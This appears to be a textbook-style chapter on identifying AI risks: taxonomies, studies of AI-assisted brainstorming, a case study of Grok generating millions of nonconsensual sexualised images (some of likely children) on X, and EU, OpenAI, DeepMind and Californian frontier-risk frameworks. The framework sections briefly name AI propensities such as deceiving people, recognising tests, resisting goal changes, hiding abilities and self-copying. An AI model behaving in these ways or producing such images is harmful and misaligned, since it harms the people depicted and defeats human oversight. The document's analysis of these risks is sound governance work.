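The six categories in the table come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks collected from existing taxonomies and similar frameworks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 of these sources. The first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43. The total includes duplicates, since different writers often describe the same concern in different words.

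The repository classifies each risk in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The missed smell of gas is an unintentional error by an AI system after deployment, while a human causes the false invoice on purpose. If every risk on the agency's list were an accident, classifying them this way would show that nobody had thought about attackers.

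The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) divides into 24 subdomains. The table omits one domain, socioeconomic and environmental harm. A letting agency might skip this domain because it seems too broad for an email tool, and so fail to ask what happens if the agency dismisses the employees who know which tenants are frail or live alone.

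A taxonomy lists risks without showing which ones matter for a particular application. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue that this should be decided by looking at how the model will be used. An occasional invented detail may be harmless in a film review summary that someone makes for themselves, but dangerous in a lawyer's summary of a contract. In their use-based approach, the analyst considers the use and its context, such as who will read the output, alongside the model, its training data and the prompt.

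Piorkowski and colleagues also want each risk assigned to the people who know about its source, at the stage when they can assess it. In the letting agency, the developer knows what the prompt contains, but only the staff know what they do with a summary. If the agency later used the same model to write advertisements, it could reuse its notes on the model and examine only what had changed. This division of work is sensible, but Piorkowski and colleagues present it as an initial design and illustrate it with a few risks.

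The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to always consider several fixed categories of risk. Fixed categories make it harder for developers to leave out an inconvenient risk, but they can't reflect every use of a model.

### What later studies add

*RiskLens* (2026) describes other tools like Farsight, including ExploreGen and BLIP. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Two studies have since examined when machine-made suggestions help.

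Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, suspected that people who volunteer to test such tools already care about harm, so they advertised a study of model evaluation in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. The 29 participants looked for harms in their own projects, first without help and then with stories written by a language model. Some received ordinary stories about how a system like theirs could hurt people, and others received "sticky stories", the researchers' term for stories that are concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repair, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

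People who read ordinary stories added an average of 0.31 categories of harm to those they had already found, while people who read sticky stories added 1.38. The ordinary-story readers also spent half as long on the task (8.3 minutes against 16.6), and one asked whether he could copy and paste a story into the form. Everyone worked without stories first, so the study can't separate the effect of having a story from the effect of practice. The comparison between the two kinds of story is sounder because both came second. It suggests that generating examples is not enough if developers only skim them. But the measure was again the number of categories, and a dramatic story could also draw attention to unlikely harms.

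*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) studied teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys, some with an AI assistant and some without. For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas, counting benefits and remedies as well as risks. They listed 96 risks, 20% more than the 80 listed by teams without it. For the kidney system, teams with the assistant listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42.

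Five experts, who agreed with one another much of the time, rated the ideas. For the chatbot, they rated the risks that assisted teams identified as more plausible, probable and severe. For the kidney system, the assisted teams' risks were more unusual but no better on those three measures. Govers and colleagues conclude that the assistant helps most when a team knows enough about a subject to build on its suggestions. They also noticed that the risks people thought of themselves more often concerned society and the long term, while those the AI suggested mostly concerned what a model can do.

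The teams preferred to think for themselves first and turn to the assistant when they ran out of ideas. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. Teams also turned to it when they were short of time, and one participant admitted that they then became less critical of its answers.

There is good reason to be critical of lists of harms generated by AI assistants. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) used AI assistants to extract every proposed safeguard from a set of documents. The assistants missed some, merged others and occasionally invented one, so the researchers checked the whole database by hand. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But a list of imagined harms is harder to check than a list extracted from a document, because the team has no original to compare it with.

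### Comparing the lists with real incidents

None of these experiments followed the applications to see which harms occurred. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison between the risks that developers and researchers write down and the harms that reach the news. The developers' risks come from model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers' risks come from the MIT repository, and the harms come from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

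| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical faults together made up about four fifths of the risks developers listed but about half of the incidents. The largest gap was in malicious use, especially fraud. One model card for a video generator listed as a risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which describes a hazard without naming the harm it could lead to. Someone working through the category of malicious use would then ask what happens if a scammer uses such a face to impersonate a relative.

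The percentages measure relative emphasis, so a small share does not prove that developers overlooked a risk. A gradual loss of skill or independence seldom makes the news, so the percentages also do not show that researchers worry too much about overreliance. Rao and colleagues did not match incidents to the individual models that caused them.

A sound list can also cover only some of the risks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares incidents with a well-known list of security weaknesses in language models. More than a third of the incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list's scope. Many involved other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, and the study rightly attributes the mismatch to how it collected incidents. But a company that used only this list to examine a hiring system would find no question about discrimination.

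### Does a checklist make people stop looking?

Critics of checklists worry that people will mistake a completed form for a complete analysis. One of the MIT repository's creators called it a "comprehensive checklist" in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, though he wanted to use it to find gaps in what organisations do. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that even the most thorough taxonomy in the repository's first review missed about 30% of the risks found across all the taxonomies reviewed. If a harm has no category, a team may never ask about it, as when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in 2025 without a specific test for flattery.

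People also fill in forms without thinking. At a technology organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, one team completed its risk templates after the work was done, just to show clients that it had complied. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards on Hugging Face with a section on risk. About 85% of these sections contained nothing substantial, and most of those still had the template's original wording.

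This is strong evidence that a checklist can become a formality, but weaker evidence that checklists narrow the thinking of people who take them seriously, because none of these studies measured that directly. The Farsight and sticky-story experiments show that suggestions can widen what people consider, at least for an hour. The written guide also contained a taxonomy, but the people who used it did not name more harms afterwards, so the benefit seems to depend on how a tool presents its categories.

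A premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, can help people think beyond a checklist. The letting agency's staff would imagine that a year has passed and the email tool has failed badly, and each would write down why before anyone spoke. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when told to treat it as certain than when told it was only possible. Placing the event in the past or the future made little difference by itself. Popular accounts often cite the experiment as evidence that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for a future outcome, but the researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct. A premortem may still help, since it gives people permission to criticise a plan.

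The letting agency could hold its premortem before anyone sees the categories, so that they add to the staff's own ideas instead of replacing them. It could then work through two taxonomies, as Koessler and Schuett advise, and add categories from the complaints it has received. A checklist based on their own trust's incident reports would have prompted the two antibiotic teams to ask about omitted doses.

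## Grok's image editing and the duty to foresee misuse

An analysis of foreseeable misuse can help developers notice malicious uses they tend to leave off their lists of risks. The analyst looks at a product's features and asks how some people will use them against the developer's wishes. In December 2025, the social network X released a photo-editing feature. Within days, many users were using it to undress women in photos without their consent.

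### What happened on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Musk's AI company. X has built it into the network in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The image-editing feature was introduced on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly as a reply.

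Users began flooding X with sexualized images made by Grok on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Users also asked for transparent clothing and sexual poses, and some used photos of children.

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited the feature to paying users, but Futurism pointed out that they could still use it to undress people. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes two stricter measures that X announced on 14 January. The Grok account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, anywhere. Grok would also stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing, but only in places where such pictures are illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million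 sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people.

Journalists who asked about the problem at first received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). An X spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content faces the same consequences as someone who uploads it. This answer holds the user responsible and leaves open what X should have done before it launched the feature.

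### How many images, and how anyone knows

The most detailed estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days and classified them with the help of AI. It then scaled up the results, so each sampled image represents about 231 images on X.

| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
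|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The figure for children is based on 101 pictures, so it is less exact than it looks. With a random sample of this size, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age from a picture could add to the error. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's table doesn't support treating the estimate as a minimum, or replacing "sexualised" with a legal category that is narrower in many countries.

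The three million figure is not a count of victims, because one person may appear in many pictures, and a picture alone does not show whether the person in it is real or consented.

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, The Decoder reports. CCDH's figure for women was close to this, at almost two million in 11 days. For *Grok Unleashed*, Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics collected a different set of 20,000 Grok images, from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, four fifths of whom appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger. This is four times CCDH's share, but it includes images that were not sexualised.

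All three counts cover only X. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for child abuse images online, found that people had also used the standalone Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

### Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse

The EU's AI Act defines the two ideas on which a misuse analysis depends. The "intended purpose" of an AI system is the use its provider (the company that puts it on the market) intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and public statements count as evidence of it. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI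 systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged.

Musk's picture of himself suggests that the company welcomed the use of Grok to put willing people in bikinis. Doing this to a stranger without consent takes the same request and the same software, so a provider that encourages the consensual use should expect this misuse too.

A misuse can be foreseeable even when the terms of service ban it. If anything, the ban shows that someone at the company had thought of it. The mention of other systems is also relevant, because someone could program automated accounts to send Grok thousands of requests.

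### Working through the feature

An analyst could have examined the feature in four steps before its launch, using only what anyone could know by 28 December 2025.

The analyst begins by listing the feature's intended uses, its users and the third parties it could affect. Intended uses might include putting a hat on a dog, restoring a faded portrait or making a joke out of a politician's photo. The users are X's account holders, some of them teenagers. The third parties, the most important group here, are the people in the photographs. People who edit pictures on a home computer mostly edit their own, but on X the user and the person in the picture are often strangers, and that person may not have an account.

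Next, the analyst takes a harmless use and changes one element at a time.

| Element | Harmless use | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| User | A woman edits her own holiday photo | Her former partner edits it and undresses her |
| Aim | A man makes a friend laugh | He threatens to send the picture to the friend's employer |
| Target | An adult asks for a picture of herself in a bikini | The person in the picture is a child |
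| Scale | One person makes one picture | Hundreds of people copy the request under the same woman's post |

Changing two elements at once reveals more risks than changing one. If the user is a pupil and the target is a classmate, the result is a form of school bullying that a company's adult staff might not think of.

In the third step, the analyst looks for precedents. There were many:

- A website devoted to pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people, opened in 2018. It had about 12 million monthly users by November 2023.
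- In 2023 the safety analysis of an image generator listed sexual images made without consent as an effect of weak data filters.
- In January 2024 AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X itself, where one post reportedly reached 47 million views. Microsoft changed its own image generator in response.
- From March 2025 British law required platforms such as X to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.
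- In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, as TechSpot recalls.

These warnings came before the new feature existed, but they showed that many people wanted such images, that the images spread on X, and that xAI was willing to let Grok produce sexual material. Oliver Marsh of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says that X's problem with such images went well beyond Grok and, in *Sexualized images on X*, accuses the company of blocking the group's research into it.

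The last step is to ask what the design makes easier. Someone who uses a specialised website to digitally undress a neighbour has to find the site, save a photo, upload it and perhaps pay. With Grok, the photo was already on X, a user could request the edit by replying to it, and editing was free until January. Grok's public reply also changed the harm by putting the altered picture in front of other users, possibly including the victim and people who knew her, and by showing every onlooker the wording of a request that worked.

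The analyst can use these four steps to write a risk scenario in which a stranger replies to a woman's photo with a request to undress her, Grok posts the result, and other users copy the request. The analyst can then test that request before launch and propose safeguards. Grok could refuse to remove clothing from photos of real people, show results only to the person who asked, or let account holders switch off editing of their pictures. Each safeguard has a drawback. A refusal, for instance, would also disappoint someone who wants to see how a swimsuit would suit her. X introduced this kind of refusal 16 days after the feature appeared, so it could probably have had one ready at launch.

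### What the Digital Services Act requires before a launch

When the scandal began, the AI Act did not prohibit tools that undress people. The EU's main instrument was the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, which places the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Under the DSA, these risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to refer to risks from the most capable models.

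Platforms must repeat the assessment every year. They must also do another before deploying any function that is likely to have a critical impact on their risks, and send the report to the European Commission. This makes them look for risks when it is most useful, while they can still change the product. But the platform itself first judges whether a new function is critical, so a company that fails to foresee a misuse may also fail to notice that it must file a report.

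The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two questions about Grok: whether X diligently assessed and mitigated the systemic risks of building Grok's functions into its platform, and whether it completed and sent the extra report before deploying them. The Commission added that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is a suspicion rather than a finding.

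Vergnolle studied X's published risk reports and found that none of the three annual ones mentioned Grok as a risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on that argument, and on 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described the investigation's outcome as undecided. *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs its court challenge* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is also contesting a €120 million DSA fine in court, but that fine concerns other matters, including X's blue checkmarks.

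Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a separate case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. In February it decided that xAI, the company behind Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. It could still investigate X, and it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without a verified age could, in certain conditions, see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom made no finding on the company's duties towards children. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the case remains open, and another update is due before the end of the year. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional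 notice and let X respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Failing to foresee, and failing to act

A company can fail to foresee a misuse, or it can foresee the misuse and launch anyway. The woman in the photograph is equally harmed either way, but the two failures have different causes and remedies.

In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission made separate preliminary findings on how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, analysed the risk of scam advertisements and how it acted on that risk. The Commission found that Meta's analysis was inadequate and paid too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly. It also found that Meta's countermeasures were weak, even though Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual reports. Meta may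 still contest both findings.

For Grok, the answer depends on what people at X and xAI wrote and knew before 29 December. Suppose investigators obtained all the documents about the feature from before that date. They might find any of the following:

| What the documents contain | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment of the feature | Nobody looked | A rule that no feature launches without an assessment |
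| An assessment that omits undressing | Nobody foresaw it | A search for precedents, and reviewers from outside the company |
| An assessment that calls undressing a low risk | Someone foresaw it and misjudged it | A test with realistic requests |
| An assessment that calls it a high risk | Someone foresaw it, and the company launched anyway | Safety staff with the power to delay a launch |

The public evidence does not show which row is right. The annual reports don't mention Grok, which fits the first row, but the company also wrote other documents. Vergnolle favours the last row, writing that somebody removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She relies partly on press reports and on claims in lawsuits that no court has upheld. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If true,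 this could explain any row, because a team that small may have no time to look for risks and no authority to object.

From 31 December, X no longer had to foresee the misuse, because anyone at the company could see the pictures on its own network. X took more than a week to restrict the feature to paying users and two weeks to announce that Grok would stop editing people into revealing clothing. This delay was a failure to act, whatever the documents from before the launch contain.

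### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

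The ban covers apps whose purpose is to undress people in pictures. It also covers a general image tool that meets two conditions. First, such pictures must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the tool's design, without significant technical modification. Second, the tool must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that the provider observes or people report. Providers must now guard against foreseeable misuse in order to sell the product, whereas the DSA had required them to report on it.

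The amending regulation gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and pictures. Developers can also test whether their safeguards against child abuse material work, as long as national law gives them a defence for making such material in a test.

The ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. It applies to pictures that show exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and the regulation expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, such as an ordinary bikini picture of an adult. The ban on use, as opposed to sale, applies only to "deployers", which excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law therefore still has to deal with private individuals who use these systems to undress people in pictures.

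Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban was only one day old, too new to judge, but these sites exist to do what it forbids, so regulators can act against them without analysing foreseeable misuse.

### Is "foreseeable" only hindsight?

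People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A company could fairly complain that a photo editor has hundreds of conceivable misuses, including forged receipts, faked injuries for insurance claims and doctored evidence. Most never cause a scandal. A judge who knows which misuse caused one can single it out and call it foreseeable.

One protection against this is to use only evidence from before the launch. The five precedents above all meet that standard, and they concern this particular misuse. A company that could examine only a few misuses would have had good reason to include this one, because it was already common and the harm was severe. The prediction should also be judged at the right level of detail. Predicting that users would undress people in images without their consent was much easier than predicting that some would put a Holocaust survivor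 in a swastika bikini, which no analyst could have been expected to foresee.

The word "reproducible" in the new ban offers better protection because a test can now settle part of the argument about what people should have expected. If an ordinary request repeatedly produces the forbidden picture, a tester could have found this before launch, and a court can check it afterwards without guessing what anyone was thinking. The test does not show how many people will make such requests.

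The objection is stronger when applied to the scale of the misuse. An analyst could not have predicted from the precedents that Grok would produce three million sexualised images in 11 days, or that Musk would set off the surge with a picture of himself. But X could have offered the feature to a few thousand users first and looked at what they made. If they had behaved like later users, more than half of the first hundred pictures would have been sexualised.

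## The European Union's procedure for finding systemic risks

X had to assess risks because it runs a large online platform. The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, whatever products use those models. The companies must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to these models, but the Act does not explain how to find those risks. The European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill this gap. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts wrote over nine months, contains the procedure.

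The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The experts assumed that the chapter would apply to between five and 15 companies.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and must satisfy the Act another way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signing as a way to reduce paperwork and legal uncertainty. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's objectives, reproduced by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*.

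Signatories must complete the whole procedure at least once before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter checks during development and after release.

### From candidates to systemic risks

A provider starts with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The chapter gives examples that the provider must draw on, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to mental health, concentration of power, and intimate images made without consent. The provider then compiles a list of candidates, taking into account:

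- information that does not depend on a particular model, such as research, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or the public
- what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses
- warnings from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), from the Office's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and from international bodies that the Office endorses

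The provider must consider all of these but can choose its methods. One company might survey vulnerable users, while another might search the web.

Next, the provider examines the nature of each candidate risk. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Six further characteristics strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as that the harm may happen too fast for anyone to respond or may be hard to reverse.

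The provider also examines where the risk could come from. The chapter lists 37 possible sources of three kinds.

| Kind of source | Number listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the model can do | 14 | Hacking, deceiving people, recognising that it is being tested |
| Propensities: what the model tends to do | 10 | Inventing facts, discriminating, resisting changes to its goals |
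| Affordances and context: what the set-up and surroundings make possible | 13 | Access to tools, number of users, amount of human oversight |

The last row covers what Ziosi and colleagues found companies address least systematically. A provider that follows the chapter has to do more than test the model by itself.

The chapter contains no formula for weighing these sources. This avoids the false precision of multiplying scores, as teams do in FMEA, but two careful providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same candidate.

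### The four risks that every provider must assess

Whatever else a provider finds, it must always assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm.** The model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident, or makes the result much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
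- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these, the provider must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use a different kind of limit if tiers are unsuitable.

### A worked example: unmasking anonymous writers

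Suppose a provider is about to release a model that can search the web and compare thousands of texts. Its testers notice that the model is good at working out who wrote an anonymous post. The provider adds this risk to its list of candidates because it threatens privacy and freedom of expression, two of the chapter's examples, even though it is not one of the four. The provider reads the research on identifying authors, looks for past cases, and interviews journalists and people who have escaped violent partners.

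It then asks whether the risk is systemic.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Is it specific to the most advanced models? | Arguably. A patient person could always compare writing styles, but not for 10,000 accounts in an afternoon. |
| Would it have a significant impact in the EU? | Yes, if people stopped reporting wrongdoing or discussing illnesses online for fear of exposure. |
| Could it spread at scale? | Yes. Any product that combines the model with web search could do the same. |
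| Could anyone reverse the harm? | No. Nobody can make a name secret again. |

One source of the risk is the model's capability to compare texts and use search tools. Another is its propensity to sound certain when wrong, which could expose someone who wrote nothing. The relevant affordances are web access and a large number of users.

The answer in the first row matters most. If the provider decides that ordinary software can unmask people almost as well as an advanced model can, the risk is not specific to advanced models and is removed from the list, however much harm it might do. A provider with a launch date to meet has a reason to prefer that answer.

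If the risk stays on the list, the provider must write scenarios for it. The chapter requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". In one possible scenario, a nurse writes under a pseudonym about unsafe staffing at her hospital. A manager gives the model her posts and three years of the staff newsletter, and asks who the author is. The model names her, and the hospital finds a reason to dismiss her. In another, a foreign government's security service builds software around the model and uses it to identify every member of a forum for exiles.

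The choice of scenario affects the tests, because evaluators must be at least as skilled at bringing out a model's full abilities as the people who would misuse it in the scenario. A test based on the hospital manager may involve a single typed question, while one based on the security service needs skilled engineers and several weeks. If the provider writes only the hospital manager scenario, its tests could make the risk look much smaller than it is.

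The provider next estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with a limit it has set. It might decide that the model must not name the right author more than once in a hundred attempts. If the model exceeds that limit, the provider has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse to identify private individuals, and repeat the procedure before release.

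### Models that are as safe as existing ones

Companies often release a smaller or cheaper version of a model they already sell. The chapter allows lighter treatment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk, and three conditions apply:

- After identifying the new model's risks, the provider foresees no materially different scenario.
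- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

If the new model meets these conditions, the provider does not have to have outside experts evaluate it for that risk or give independent evaluators free access to study it. The provider also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report, but it must still identify the risks. If the new model can search the web and the reference model could not, the unmasking scenario is materially different, even if both models get identical scores.

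The exemption has two weaknesses. First, a reference model must have completed the full procedure or have been on the market before July 2025, so an older model can serve as the standard of safety without ever having gone through the procedure. The provider only has to know the model well and have no reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Second, the exemption depends on the provider to think of new risk scenarios. A provider that overlooked unmasking when assessing the old model will probably overlook it again, and so find no new scenario.

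### What OpenAI made of it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets legal requirements in the EU and California. Both rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or hold a model back. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

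The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI put risks it understood less well, such as a model that copies itself or hides its abilities, into separate research categories. The revision also dropped persuasion, which the first version had tracked.

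Unmasking would probably not count as severe, because OpenAI had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The requirement that a risk be measurable is more questionable. It makes sense for a company that wants to set thresholds, but a risk that nobody has found a way to test for can be just as serious.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only the Code's four risks. It defines cyber offence and CBRN risk in almost the same words as the Code, and its definition of loss of control includes crimes taken from Californian law, such as extortion and theft. The framework sets out three tiers for each risk except manipulation. A model reaches the second CBRN tier, for example, if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

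OpenAI's public document gives no risk tier for manipulation, although it says "this risk tier" may change substantially with further research. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which may be visible only in the behaviour of many accounts, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The public document is a summary, so the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain them.

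OpenAI is also vague about how it would add a new risk to the list. It describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. Senior staff and an internal Safety Advisory Group can propose changes, and the legal department oversees them. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days. But the framework gives no criteria for adding a category. It also doesn't list the risks that OpenAI considered and rejected, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI examined threats to privacy and found them too small, or never examined them.

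### Google DeepMind's framework and California's law

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does have a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm on a large scale. The framework also has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Like OpenAI's framework, it has no category outside the Code's four categories.

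California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

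| Risk | Code of Practice | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN harm | Always assessed | Biological and chemical tracked | Tiers | Threshold | Covered |
| Cyber offence | Always assessed | Tracked | Tiers | Threshold | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Self-improvement tracked, other parts under research | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold for AI research, the rest exploratory | Covered |
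| Harmful manipulation | Always assessed | Not tracked | Listed, no published tiers | Threshold | Not covered |
| Other risks | Provider must search for them | None tracked | None listed | None listed | Not covered |

SB 53 does not require developers to search for further kinds of risk. It would not cover the unmasking of 10,000 people, because that harm consists of many small incidents and may kill nobody. The Californian law goes further than the Code in two respects. It requires developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code, according to CSET, requires only summaries, and only under limited conditions. It also expressly covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, an issue the EU is still debating.

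### Do fixed categories help or distract?

Fixed risk categories set a minimum for every provider and let outsiders compare providers. The gap in OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is easy to see because the Code requires tiers for it and Google DeepMind has published a threshold. Without a minimum, companies leave risks out. In July 2025, the month the Code appeared, CSET cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. A year later, most likely because of the Code, it added manipulation to its list in a document written to meet legal requirements.

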